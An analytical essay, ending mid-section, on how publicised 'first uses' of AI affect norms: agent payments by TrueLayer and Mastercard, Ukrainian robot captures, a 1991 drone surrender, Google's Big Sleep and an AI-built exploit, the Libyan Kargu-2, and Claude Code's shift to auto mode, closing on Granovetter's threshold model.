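# How a Publicised First Use Changes What AI Is Allowed to Do

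## What a norm is, and how to tell that one has moved

A publicised first is an act that the press widely reports as the first of its kind, whether or not it was. Many such reports now concern AI systems, in fields including war, computer crime and shopping. A norm is a shared standard of what is proper for a given kind of actor to do. A publicised first may affect a norm because people who learn that a machine has done something new may conclude that machines are allowed to do it. They may equally ignore the news or object.

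In one small example, the London payments company TrueLayer announced on 27 November 2026 that an AI agent had paid a British retailer, the pizza chain Papa Johns, straight from a customer's bank account, without a card. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that can take actions such as placing an order. *Papa John's AI agent pays from a bank account* (Dina, 2026) reports that the order was nine mini margheritas. TrueLayer ran the trial with banks including Lloyds and NatWest, inside a testing programme of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. TrueLayer's chief executive, Francesco Simoneschi, predicted that such payments would spread from pizza to "everything else".

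Simoneschi is right only if the software works and shoppers, banks and regulators come to regard it as proper for a program to spend a person's money. We can't judge whether news of nine pizzas brings them closer to that view without knowing what would have to change and how to tell that it had.

### Norms, attitudes and written rules

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report general agreement that a norm is "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Because the standard depends on who is acting, people who think it ordinary for someone to buy lunch with a colleague's money, at the colleague's request, may not think it ordinary for a program to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is "appropriate,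 allowed, required, or forbidden", and most first uses of AI raise the question of what is allowed. Calling something a norm does not mean approving of it. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slavery also rested on norms, because slaveholders and many others believed it appropriate.

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990), a psychology paper on littering in public places, separates descriptive norms, which concern what most others do, from injunctive norms, which concern what most others approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict, as when everyone drops litter and everyone frowns on it. In either case, people are guided by their beliefs about others, and those beliefs may be wrong. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri builds a theory on this point. According to a review of her book *Norms in the Wild*, she treats norms as rules that people prefer to follow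 on condition that they hold certain expectations about others. If that is right, a single news report could change behaviour by changing what people expect of each other, without changing anyone's tastes.

Coding agents offer an example of a descriptive norm. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", an automated check reviews each action instead of the user. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Willison recounted Anthropic staff saying at a public event that "almost every single person" at the company uses this mode. A programmer who reads that remark forms a belief about what other programmers do.

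The same programmer may also believe that colleagues would blame anyone who let an agent alter a live customer database unwatched. This belief is part of an injunctive norm because it concerns what other people approve of. Official advice can reinforce it. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The programmer's private attitude is separate from the norm. Someone may find the caution excessive, but if they never say so, their view does little to change what others believe.

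Formal rules are the written part of a norm. Neely (2026) notes in *The first agent payment was a pizza* that Citi has changed its terms so that customers who give an outside company's AI agent access to their account bear the losses, even after a hack, and that Wells Fargo also holds customers liable for what their agents do. Terms like these establish who pays, but they don't show whether customers think it sensible to give an agent access to their account, or whether they believe other customers think so.

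### What "AI did it" can mean

Reports that "AI did" something often leave out what the people involved were doing. Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person approving each step. Engineers have long graded it on scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry uses a similar scale for self-driving. For AI agents, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, finds that researchers measure autonomy by the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role.

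The user's role is the most helpful of these for studying norms, because it shows who could have said no. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five such roles. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or a risk specified in advance, and an observer can only watch. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a good deal if it runs all day unsupervised.

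For sorting public claims a coarser scale is enough. Either a person approves each act, or a person supervises and can stop the system, or no person takes part while it acts. (The "approver" of Feng and colleagues falls under supervision on this scale, since that user sees only the exceptional cases.)

Accounts of the pizza order fit all three descriptions. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Agent Just Bought Nine Pizzas With No Card*, begins by saying that the agent bought dinner and "paid for it itself", which sounds as though nobody else was involved. Faisal later says that the agent requested payment only after the customers had told it about the occasion and their dietary needs, settled on the margheritas and confirmed the order, so in this version people approved the act. TrueLayer describes a payment arrangement that could run with much less attention, under the customer's supervision: the customer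 sets spending limits once, the bank declines anything above them, and the customer can cancel at any time.

Readers may also misunderstand whose agent it was. Neely points out that it belonged to Papa Johns, so it acted for the seller. Someone who pictures a personal assistant shopping for its owner has a different act in mind, and may draw the wrong lesson about what has become acceptable.

People also shift between these roles without announcing it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. Newer users let the agent run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent, from approving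 each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of the difference may come from who keeps using Claude Code, since people who dislike delegating have less reason to continue.

### Which first?

TrueLayer claimed only that this was the first time an AI agent had completed a "Pay by Bank" payment to "a named UK retailer". Without those two qualifiers, the claim would be hard to defend. A month earlier, Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, had already reported a boom in purchases by agents. In June, Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents will soon be able to make Visa payments for you*, described a deal between the AI company OpenAI and the card network Visa. Feng and colleagues had listed online shopping among the abilities of agents in 2025.

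The first occurrence of an act is the earliest time it happened. Probably nobody knows when an AI agent first bought something, because a hobbyist who gave a program a card number would have left no public trace. The first known occurrence is the earliest one on record, and it changes whenever somebody finds an older record. The publicised first is the one that people heard about, and it may come long after the other two. Outsiders may struggle to establish the order of events in some fields, such as war, where Ukraine has announced the first capture of a position by robots.

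Norms rest on beliefs about other people, so a first use must be publicised to shift them widely. An unreported use can still change what its few witnesses regard as normal, but it cannot change the views of a country's shoppers or bank regulators.

### Four signs that a norm has moved

Finnemore and Sikkink say that researchers have only indirect evidence of norms, as they do of most other motives for political action. For AI, four kinds of evidence suggest that a norm has moved: other actors copy the first use, actors stop justifying that kind of use, written rules change, and measured approval changes.

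Copying is the easiest of these to count. According to Neely, Uber told investors that outside AI agents had placed four ride bookings and about 500 food orders in Halloween week, out of roughly 320 million. That is fewer than two in a million. The week fell before the pizza announcement, so the figure gives a baseline for measuring any later rise. Copying is weak evidence of approval, though. People may take up a practice because it is cheap, while still thinking it slightly improper. A first use may also attract attention without setting the pattern for later use. Neely recalls that the first commercial bitcoin transaction, in 2010, also bought Papa Johns pizzas, yet most bitcoin turnover today is trading.

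Justification takes more interpretation. As opposition to land mines grew in the 1990s, the United States kept using them in South Korea and explained publicly why it felt compelled to. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as evidence that it recognised the emerging norm against mines. Without the norm, they argue, there would be "no need to mention, explain, or justify" the mines. Governments don't feel obliged to explain why their soldiers carry rifles. The example also shows why Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish the strength of a norm from behaviour. American conduct in Korea had not changed, so anyone looking only at conduct would have missed the norm. Once people have fully absorbed a norm, following it provokes no reaction because they take it for granted.

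The same reasoning applies to Claude Code. In March 2026 the default setting required the user's approval for every file the agent wrote and every command it ran, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this "purposefully conservative". From 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans. Anthropic defended the change in a post with a listed reading time of sixteen minutes, full of test results and customer cases. A company writes at that length when it expects readers to believe that a person should check what an agent does. TrueLayer stresses spending limits and never sharing passwords with the agent, which suggests that it has a similar expectation about money.

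Companies' statements about safeguards are hard to interpret, because safeguards also help sell the product and a firm under a financial regulator writes partly for the regulator. Silence is no easier to interpret. An actor may stop explaining an act because everyone accepts it, because nobody asks any more, or because the actor has begun to hide it. A decline in justification therefore counts most when the act remains public and critics can still object.

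Written rules are convenient evidence because they have a clear date and text, but the same rule can both accept a practice and discourage it. Citi's new terms in a sense accept AI agents with access to bank accounts, since they treat them as something customers will have. They also make the customer bear the losses, which is a reason to avoid using one. A new rule can also forbid what a first use has just shown to be possible.

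To measure a change in approval, a researcher has to put the same question to comparable people before and after the event. "Do you think it is acceptable for an AI agent to pay your bills?" measures a private attitude, whereas "Do you think most people find it acceptable?" measures the injunctive norm. Clicks are a poor substitute for either question, because people may click by reflex, whatever they think an agent should be allowed to do. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, which Anthropic takes as a hint that many people approve the requests by reflex.

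### Cause or symptom

Even if all four signs appear after a publicised first use, that use may not have caused them. It may have changed people's expectations, or it may have happened when it did because the technology had become good enough or because people had already stopped minding, in which case the publicity only revealed a change already under way.

Many Claude Code users were already working without per-action approval before Anthropic made auto mode the default. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the software to stop asking about commands. Anthropic cited these habits when it explained the change, so behaviour helped to produce the rule. An observer who began watching on 14 August would see only the new default and then many people working without per-action approval, and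 could easily conclude that the rule came first. The rule may well have affected behaviour too, since people who had never touched the setting now begin in auto mode, and a default signals what its maker regards as normal use.

The timing of a change is a partial test of what caused it. Anthropic used this test to examine whether better models explain why people let Claude Code work for longer. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If better models were the whole explanation, the figure should have jumped at each release. It rose smoothly, so Anthropic inferred that other things were contributing, including heavy users' growing trust. By the same logic, a sudden jump after a publicised first use would be evidence that the publicity had an effect, and an unbroken trend would be evidence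 against it.

The test can miss imitation that spreads slowly from one firm to the next, because slow spread leaves no jump. A jump can also have some other cause. TrueLayer made its announcement on Black Friday, so any rise in purchases by AI agents in the following weeks will be hard to separate from Christmas shopping. Better evidence would come from actors who cite the first use as their reason for acting, or from comparing people who heard about it with similar people who did not. A before-and-after comparison also needs a measurement that someone took before the event, without knowing that a first use was coming.

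## How an event comes to be reported as a first

People learn of a first use of AI through reports that others have shaped. Somebody who would gain from the attention announces the event and puts it in a category with no earlier members, such as assaults by machines alone. News outlets repeat the claim, often in fewer words, and some readers conclude that machines have crossed a threshold. The earlier steps left a written record, but the readers' conclusion is harder to document because none of the claimants and outlets in the cases below asked readers what they believed.

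Whether an act counts as a first depends largely on how narrowly it is described. A description can specify who did it, where, with what tool and under whose supervision. Each added detail rules out some earlier acts, and with enough details almost any act is the first of its kind. In Lisbon, according to The Paypers, the card network Mastercard announced its first purchase by an AI agent "using Portuguese card credentials". The claim may well be true, but few people outside Portugal would repeat it in that form. Qualifiers make a claim more accurate but less interesting, so anyone retelling it has a reason to leave them out.

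### The captures in Ukraine

On 9 July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in Kharkiv Oblast, in the north-east, had surrendered to its ground robots. The brigade called this the "first confirmed successful assault in modern warfare conducted exclusively by unmanned platforms" (Hubina, 2025, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*).

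Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* gives a fuller account, drawn from the brigade's video and its interviews with the operators. The brigade attacked a dugout with a small flying drone, steered through its camera, and a ground vehicle carrying three anti-tank mines. The vehicle blew up at the entrance. As another vehicle approached, two surviving soldiers held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. A reconnaissance drone led them towards the Ukrainian lines, where they lay down.

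People directed all of this. One operator recalled that the explosion had not fully destroyed the dugout, "so we got the order to hit it again". Another described using the reconnaissance drone to beckon the prisoners. Commanders chose the target, operators drove and flew the machines, and people decided to accept the surrender. The machines let the attackers stay at a distance, but nothing in the operators' account suggests that software decided whom to attack or when to stop.

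Soldiers were meant to clear the area after the robots' strike, and they entered and secured the position once the Russians had given up. The brigade's slogan, "without infantry", therefore fairly describes the fighting but not the whole operation. Within days, Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* described the same assault as having "no Ukrainian infantry present during the entire operation", which contradicts the outlet's own earlier story.

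The video supports the central events, showing the explosion and the soldiers with their sign, but it cannot show who was waiting outside the frame. Fratsyvir (2025) attributes the account to the brigade throughout *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops* and notes that the brigade did not give the date of the operation. None of these early reports cites a witness from outside the brigade, so "confirmed" in the brigade's claim meant little more than that the brigade had published footage.

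Later versions added details. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A drone lab on the front lines*, published the following month, the robot launches a rocket and broadcasts a demand to surrender or die, and seventeen Russians come out with their hands up. If this is the same operation, as the brigade, region and month suggest, the reported number of prisoners had risen from two to seventeen. The Inquirer adds that the capture improved the reputation of the brigade, which was already known for its recruitment campaign. A brigade that needs volunteers has an obvious reason to publicise an assault in which none of its soldiers died.

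Nine months later, on 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky made the claim himself, saying that an enemy position had, for the first time in the war, been "taken exclusively by unmanned platforms". The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) reports that he gave no exact location or scale, and that experts regarded the statement as mainly a PR move. One of them, the Ukrainian military analyst Ivan Stupak, guessed that the position was small and secondary, but thought a significant shift might be under way. Zelensky made the claim in a speech marking a holiday for defence workers, the day before he visited Germany, Ukraine's largest military backer, which wants to learn from Ukrainian experience.

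It isn't clear which operation Zelensky meant. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests he meant an assault north of Kharkiv by another Ukrainian unit, the Khartiia brigade, which used 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground vehicles. That assault only partly matches his description, because he spoke of Russians surrendering, while Khartiia's spokesperson mentioned only corpses in the captured position. The 3rd Brigade's 2025 operation fits better. Zelensky was either announcing that operation as a first again or describing a later one as a first that the 3rd Brigade had already claimed.

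In the remarks that these outlets quote, Zelensky did not say that the machines had acted by themselves. That claim appears in the OECD's database of AI incidents, in an entry titled *Ukrainian AI Robots Capture Enemy Position Without Infantry*. The entry is labelled "AI generated" and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. According to its summary, Ukrainian forces used ground robots and drones "powered by AI, to autonomously capture" the position. The summary also attributes to "AI systems" the 22,000 missions that Zelensky credited to ground robots over three months. A researcher using the database to count autonomous attacks could include this one, although the speech offered no basis for doing so.

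*Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, accepts the capture as a milestone but warns against over-interpreting it, because people still drive most ground robots remotely. Remote driving requires a constant link between operator and vehicle. An enemy can jam a radio link, and a fibre-optic cable limits the vehicle's range and can break. Ground robots have some autonomous functions, but mostly for narrow tasks such as identifying and highlighting enemy positions. RAND expects the robots to matter more for supply, evacuation and mine-clearing than as replacements for infantry. The Decoder reported a similar finding from the think tank CSIS, that humans still made all attack decisions in Ukraine.

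Whether the robots were autonomous matters for any norm that might follow. A reader who knows that operators controlled them may conclude that taking prisoners by remote control is acceptable. Someone who has seen only the OECD entry may conclude that armies already let software capture people.

### Iraq, 1991

If the Ukrainian claim is about surrender to a machine, a competing claim predates it by more than thirty years. In February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, a short item in the Los Angeles Times' *THE GULF WAR* reported that armed Iraqi soldiers had "tried to surrender" to a drone aircraft. An American officer had told reporters that troops in the field had never before tried to surrender to a robot.

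The US Navy still stands by the story. Its *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)* places the best-known incident on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait. The battleship *Missouri* had shelled the defenders with the help of a Pioneer, an unarmed drone that carried cameras. The battleship *Wisconsin* then flew its own Pioneer low over the island so that the defenders would hear it. Expecting more shells, they waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets in surrender. The drone's crew, far away on the ship, called the captain to ask what to do with the defenders.

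William Arkin writes in the blog post *Drone of the Day* that *Unmanned*, his book on military drones, has "completely debunked" the anecdote. He doesn't give the argument in the post, but he complains that historians have repeated the Pentagon's praise for the Pioneer without looking further. The Navy's version reads like a story that people have told many times, and the claim had already become stronger as it was retold. The newspaper described an attempt to surrender, while an article from the US military body ALSSA calls the incident "history's first ever surrender of a human soldier to a robot". Even if the Iraqis did signal to the drone, it could not take them prisoner. According to a picture caption in the image library Album, American ground troops captured them later.

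Surrender to flying drones was also familiar in Ukraine before July 2025. 404 Media mentions a famous case in 2022, after which Ukraine set up the "I Want to Live" programme. Russian soldiers could arrange a time by text message and follow a drone out of the combat zone, and the Ukrainian armed forces published video instructions. The 3rd Brigade's claim of a first surrender therefore depends on the word "ground", and its separate claim about an assault depends on the word "exclusively". prm.ua's *Game Over* opened by saying that, for the first time in the history of warfare, Russians had been captured "not by soldiers, but by machines", and specified ground drones only in the next sentence. eWeek's *Ukraine Captures Russian Position Using Only Robots in Historic First* (April 2026) opened by saying that "until now" war had always meant boots on the ground.

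### Software flaws found by AI, and an attack tool built with it

In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program can publish it for others to inspect, but a claim about the first criminal use of AI is harder to check because criminals do not explain how they work.

In late 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a security flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Big Sleep is a joint project of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers. Google Project Zero (2024) made a narrow claim. It believed that nobody had publicly reported an AI agent discovering a new memory-safety flaw that attackers could exploit in "widely used real-world software". Memory-safety flaws are mistakes in how a program reads and writes a computer's memory.

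Google had good reason to add those conditions, because a group called Team Atlanta had found another flaw in SQLite earlier that year, at an AI security contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA. Google says this result inspired it to look for a more serious flaw there. ITPro told readers that Google was claiming the first unknown bug that an AI tool had found "in the wild", and only afterwards reported Google's acknowledgement that AI tools had found other types of flaw before.

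The agent formed ideas about what might be wrong, ran tests and explained the crash it had caused. But people had first chosen the program, collected recent changes to its code and removed the trivial ones. They then gave the agent a change as a starting point and asked it to look for related mistakes that might remain. Project Zero called the results "highly experimental" and thought a conventional testing tool built for that program would probably find flaws at least as well.

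This is the best-supported first among these cases. SQLite's developers could examine the flaw themselves, and they fixed it the day Google reported it, before it had reached an official release. Google also published long extracts from the agent's work. An outsider could check almost everything except whether the discovery was the first, since nobody has a complete list of what other people's agents had found.

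The next claim came with less evidence. In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had discovered another SQLite flaw, one that, according to The Record, hackers were preparing to use. Google believed this was also a first, this time for stopping an attack as well as finding a bug. It made the claim in *A summer of security*, a post about its AI security products and partnerships that it timed for the season's biggest security conferences. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported that Google refused to explain how the agent had foiled the attackers. Secrecy may have been sensible while attackers were still active, but it left readers with only the company's word.

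On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, announced in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that it had for the first time identified criminals with a zero-day exploit "that we believe was developed with AI". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The criminals planned to use theirs against many targets at once. Google told the maker about the flaw and said that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

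Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model to help find the flaw and build the tool. It inferred this from the script, which contained many teaching-style explanations, an invented but official-looking severity score, and tidy textbook formatting typical of a language model's output. Google did not believe that they had used its own model, Gemini, and it did not name another.

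The style of the script is good evidence that a model wrote much of it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could find a flaw and then ask a model to write the code. Google argues that current models are good at spotting this type of mistake, which makes it plausible that a model found this one but does not prove it. A careful criminal could also remove the explanations from a script, so the first AI-built exploit that Google identified may only be the first whose makers left them in.

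Google's phrase "GTIG has identified" limits the claim to what one team had seen. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) called the incident "the first confirmed case of its kind", which extended the claim from Google to the whole world and presented Google's belief as confirmed. SiliconANGLE also reported that the criminals' own errors had probably interfered with successful use. The next day an AI-written entry, OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), stated that the attack had been "proactively detected and stopped". The entry expresses no doubt about whether AI developed the tool or whether Google prevented its use.

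Google had a commercial interest in the claim, because it sells security services and the same report promotes Big Sleep as a tool for defenders. That interest does not make the finding false, and Google's experience investigating intrusions makes it well placed to notice an unusual script. The commercial interest may help explain why the report's summary puts this finding at the top of its list, although the report also describes many other uses of AI by hackers, some of them arguably more advanced.

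### Mastercard's first purchases

The pizza order that TrueLayer announced in November 2026 joined a long series of payment firsts, most of them from one company. On an earnings call on 30 October 2025, Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, told analysts that the network had carried its first "agentic" transaction, a purchase that an AI agent makes for a customer. Digital Commerce 360 reported that he called such payments a growth opportunity and predicted that local payment networks would find them very hard to handle, so the claim was also a message to investors about Mastercard's competitors.

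The company then announced similar firsts in other countries. In November, Arab News' *First AI-aided transaction in Dubai promises to change way consumers shop* (2025) described an agent that bought cinema tickets in Dubai. A press release on Zawya presented the purchase as Mastercard's first such transaction outside the United States. On 28 January 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced Australia's "first fully authenticated agentic transactions on its network", for cinema tickets and lodging in the ski resort of Thredbo. New Zealand's first followed in February, again for cinema tickets.

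In March, AI agents booked airport rides through the same travel company, hoppa, in Singapore, South Korea and Hong Kong, and Mastercard announced each ride as a first for that market. By the end of the month, Mastercard listed eight Asia-Pacific markets with such transactions. It announced Ukraine's first, with PrivatBank, on 23 June and Moldova's on 8 July. Both announcements used the same subheading about a "secure, consent-based approach".

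These announcements may all be true. Nobody had claimed a Moldovan agent payment on Mastercard's network before Mastercard did. But announcing one new practice country by country produced about a dozen stories, each of them local news to its audience, whereas a single worldwide announcement would have been old news within a week.

Mastercard announced two European firsts in 2026 with different partners. On 2 March, it and the Spanish bank Santander announced "Europe's first live end-to-end payment executed by an artificial intelligence (AI) agent". The payment was for a T-shirt, according to the Independent's *Santander and Mastercard complete live payment executed by AI agent* (2026). On 2 June, Mastercard, the Dutch bank ING and the payments company Worldline announced Europe's first end-to-end agentic payment "in production". The words "in production" distinguish ING's payment from Santander's,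 which used the bank's live systems but took place in a controlled environment. ING's payment was not the first in the Netherlands, because Mastercard and another Dutch bank, Rabobank, had announced that one on 30 April.

The buyers authorised their agents in different ways. In Dubai the agent asked the customer a few questions during the purchase. In Australia the cardholder consented to the ticket purchase. Santander described payments within "predefined limits and permissions", meaning that the customer sets rules beforehand and the agent acts within them, and Mastercard's Ukrainian announcement described the same arrangement. In Hong Kong the system recorded the customer's consent and then required confirmation with a passkey, a digital key that proves who the user is. For the Rabobank payment, PPC Land (2026) reports that a customer typed a request for an experience, the agent acted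 within permissions the customer had granted in advance, and a passkey secured the confirmation. The Korean announcement describes an agent that searched for, booked and paid for a car, but does not state when a person agreed to it.

ING's customer kept the most control. According to CX Network's *Europe ushers in machine customer era*, the customer told the assistant what kind of event, date and budget to look for, picked one of its suggestions and approved the purchase. Rolfe's *ING, Worldline and Mastercard Deliver Agentic Payment Milestone* nevertheless used "Without Human Intervention" in a heading about this payment. EMARKETER's *Santander, Mastercard complete first AI-executed commerce payment* used the same phrase for Santander's payment, a few lines before mentioning the limits that the customer and the bank had set. The phrase may be defensible for the moment when money moves, but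 readers are likely to think it describes the whole purchase.

Some of the purchases were also less ordinary than they sound. According to Westpac (2026), Mastercard itself used a Westpac card to buy the tickets in New Zealand. The Rabobank customer's coffee tasting came from Priceless.com, Mastercard's own website for selling experiences, and Mastercard says that banks across Europe completed their "controlled, live" transactions on the same site. PPC Land points out that this meant Mastercard did not have to connect its system to another company's shop. Payments leave records with a bank, a merchant and a card network, so these firsts are in principle easier to check than a battlefield claim, but the firms that hold the records are the ones that made the announcements.

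### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In the cases so far, somebody wanted the credit, but when an autonomous drone attack was reported in Libya, the drone's maker denied it. The drone, the Kargu-2, is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at a target and explodes. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself by analysing images from its camera.

The story began in March 2021, when a United Nations panel of experts reported to the Security Council on the Libyan civil war. Petra Rešlová reprints the passages in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross. The panel describes a 2020 offensive by forces of the UN-backed government against those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It says supply convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems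 such as the STM Kargu-2". It says those systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

The "or" leaves unclear which kind of machine made any particular attack. The panel says the drones could attack without a data link, which describes how someone had set them up but doesn't establish that the link was off when they struck. The panel mentions "significant casualties" a paragraph later, but the grammar links them to Haftar's anti-aircraft missile systems and not clearly to anyone whom a Kargu-2 attacked. The panel doesn't call the episode a first anywhere in these passages.

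The word "first" came from outside the UN panel's report. According to UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, the writers Zachary Kallenborn and David Hambling were the first to report on the passage. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey 'possibly behind world's first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone'* quotes Kallenborn as saying that the event would probably be a historic first "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack". Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) also qualified the claim, with "if confirmed" in the text and "may" in the headline. Later, The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, summarised the UN report as saying that Kargu-2 drones had launched swarm attacks, "marking the first time" that AI-equipped drones had succeeded in an attack. This summary omitted the doubt and attributed to the UN a claim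 that the panel did not make.

The Turkish side rejected the story. The EurAsian Times reported that Ozgur Guleryuz, the chief executive of the drone's maker, STM, said an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes a Turkish official, Demir, also ruling out an autonomous attack. These denials come from interested parties. STM had advertised the Kargu-2's machine-learning software as able to act against targets including people, a claim more useful for selling the drone than for answering a UN inquiry.

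The dispute is hard to settle by looking at the drone. Kallenborn told The Verge, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". He thought the panel had heavily implied an autonomous attack. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, replied in effect that the drone can work that way but we don't know whether it did. He added that the same fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it hard to attribute any casualties to one weapon.

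Even a confirmed attack would be a first only under some definitions. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, can circle an area for up to nine hours and dive on any radar signal it detects, and some air defence systems have long had autonomous functions. A land mine also attacks without human oversight. Kallenborn responds that the Kargu-2 appears to recognise its targets with AI, and that this makes it more likely than a weapon that responds only to radar to mistake a child for a soldier. That difference is a good reason to treat the drone separately, but it also means that the claim of a first depends on "AI-based" as well as on "autonomous".

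In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu considered the argument over a first death misguided from a humanitarian point of view. Nasu thought it more important to ask whether the drone could tell fighters from civilians and recognise people who were wounded or trying to surrender. Establishing whether Libya came first would not answer those questions.

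### The claims compared

For each of these cases, no one independent of the claimant has established both that the event happened as described and that nobody had done it before.

| Reported first | Claimant | Human role | Verification | Earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi surrender to a drone, 1991 | US officer, later the US Navy | A crew flew an unarmed drone; ground troops took the prisoners | Navy affirms it; Arkin calls it debunked | None cited |
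| AI-based autonomous attack, Libya, 2020 | Analysts and press, from a UN report | Unknown; the maker says an operator approves each strike | Disputed; the drone looks the same in either mode | Harpy, some air defence systems, land mines |
| Big Sleep finds a SQLite flaw, 2024 | Google | Researchers chose the program and supplied starting points | Developers fixed the flaw; Google published extracts of the agent's work | Team Atlanta's SQLite flaw; other types of flaw |
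| Big Sleep foils an attack, 2025 | Google | Not disclosed | Google withheld the details | Big Sleep's 2024 find, which involved no known attacker |
| Surrender to ground robots, July 2025 | 3rd Assault Brigade | Operators controlled the machines; infantry entered afterwards | Brigade's video and interviews; no date for the operation | Surrenders to flying drones since 2022; perhaps Iraq, 1991 |
| Position taken by unmanned systems, April 2026 | President Zelensky | Probably remote control, going by RAND's account of ground robots | No exact place or scale given | The 3rd Brigade's own claim; perhaps Khartiia's assault |
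| Zero-day exploit built with AI, May 2026 | Google | Criminals planned the attack and used a model for support | Google's "high confidence", based largely on the style of the code | Unknown; the claim covers only what Google had identified |
| National and European agent purchases, 2025–26 | Mastercard and partner banks | Buyers set limits beforehand or approved the purchase | Announcements by the firms that hold the records | Mastercard's US transaction of 2025, then each earlier country |

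## How one act can lead many others to act

A report of a first use, accurate or exaggerated, reaches people who may be deciding whether to do something similar. Some would act whatever others did, and some never would. The report can mainly affect the rest, whose choice depends on what they think others are doing or would tolerate. Social scientists have studied how such people influence one another, mostly in settings unrelated to AI.

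### The threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) considers choices between two options, such as whether to join a riot, where the costs and benefits depend partly on how many others have joined. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. The risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, so cautious people join later than reckless ones. An "instigator" has a threshold of zero and will riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 100% will not join at all.

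The model predicts from these thresholds how many people end up acting. Let r(t) be the share of the group acting at time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. In the next period, everyone whose threshold is no higher than the current share acts, so:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

If 60% of a crowd is rioting now, the share rioting in the next period is the share of people whose thresholds are 60% or less. The process stops when the share rioting, r, equals F(r), the share with thresholds of r or less, because everyone still waiting needs to see more people rioting than there are.

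Granovetter applies this to 100 people in a square, whose thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins in because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters first. The two crowds differ by only one person, but newspapers would probably describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

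Inferring what people want from what a group does is therefore risky. Most potential users may have been close to copying a first use of AI even if nobody did, and many may have been reluctant even if everybody copied it.

Knowing the average threshold doesn't help much either. In another of Granovetter's examples, the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are bunched fairly closely around that average, the riot never grows beyond about six people. Once their standard deviation, a measure of spread, passes about 12.2, the number of rioters jumps to nearly 100, even though the average is still 25.

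Chance also affects how far a riot spreads. Suppose that every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a large city, and that crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of the crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14% will contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So at most one person will riot in just over half of the crowds, even though everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly one person at each threshold.

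### Ten firms and one announcement

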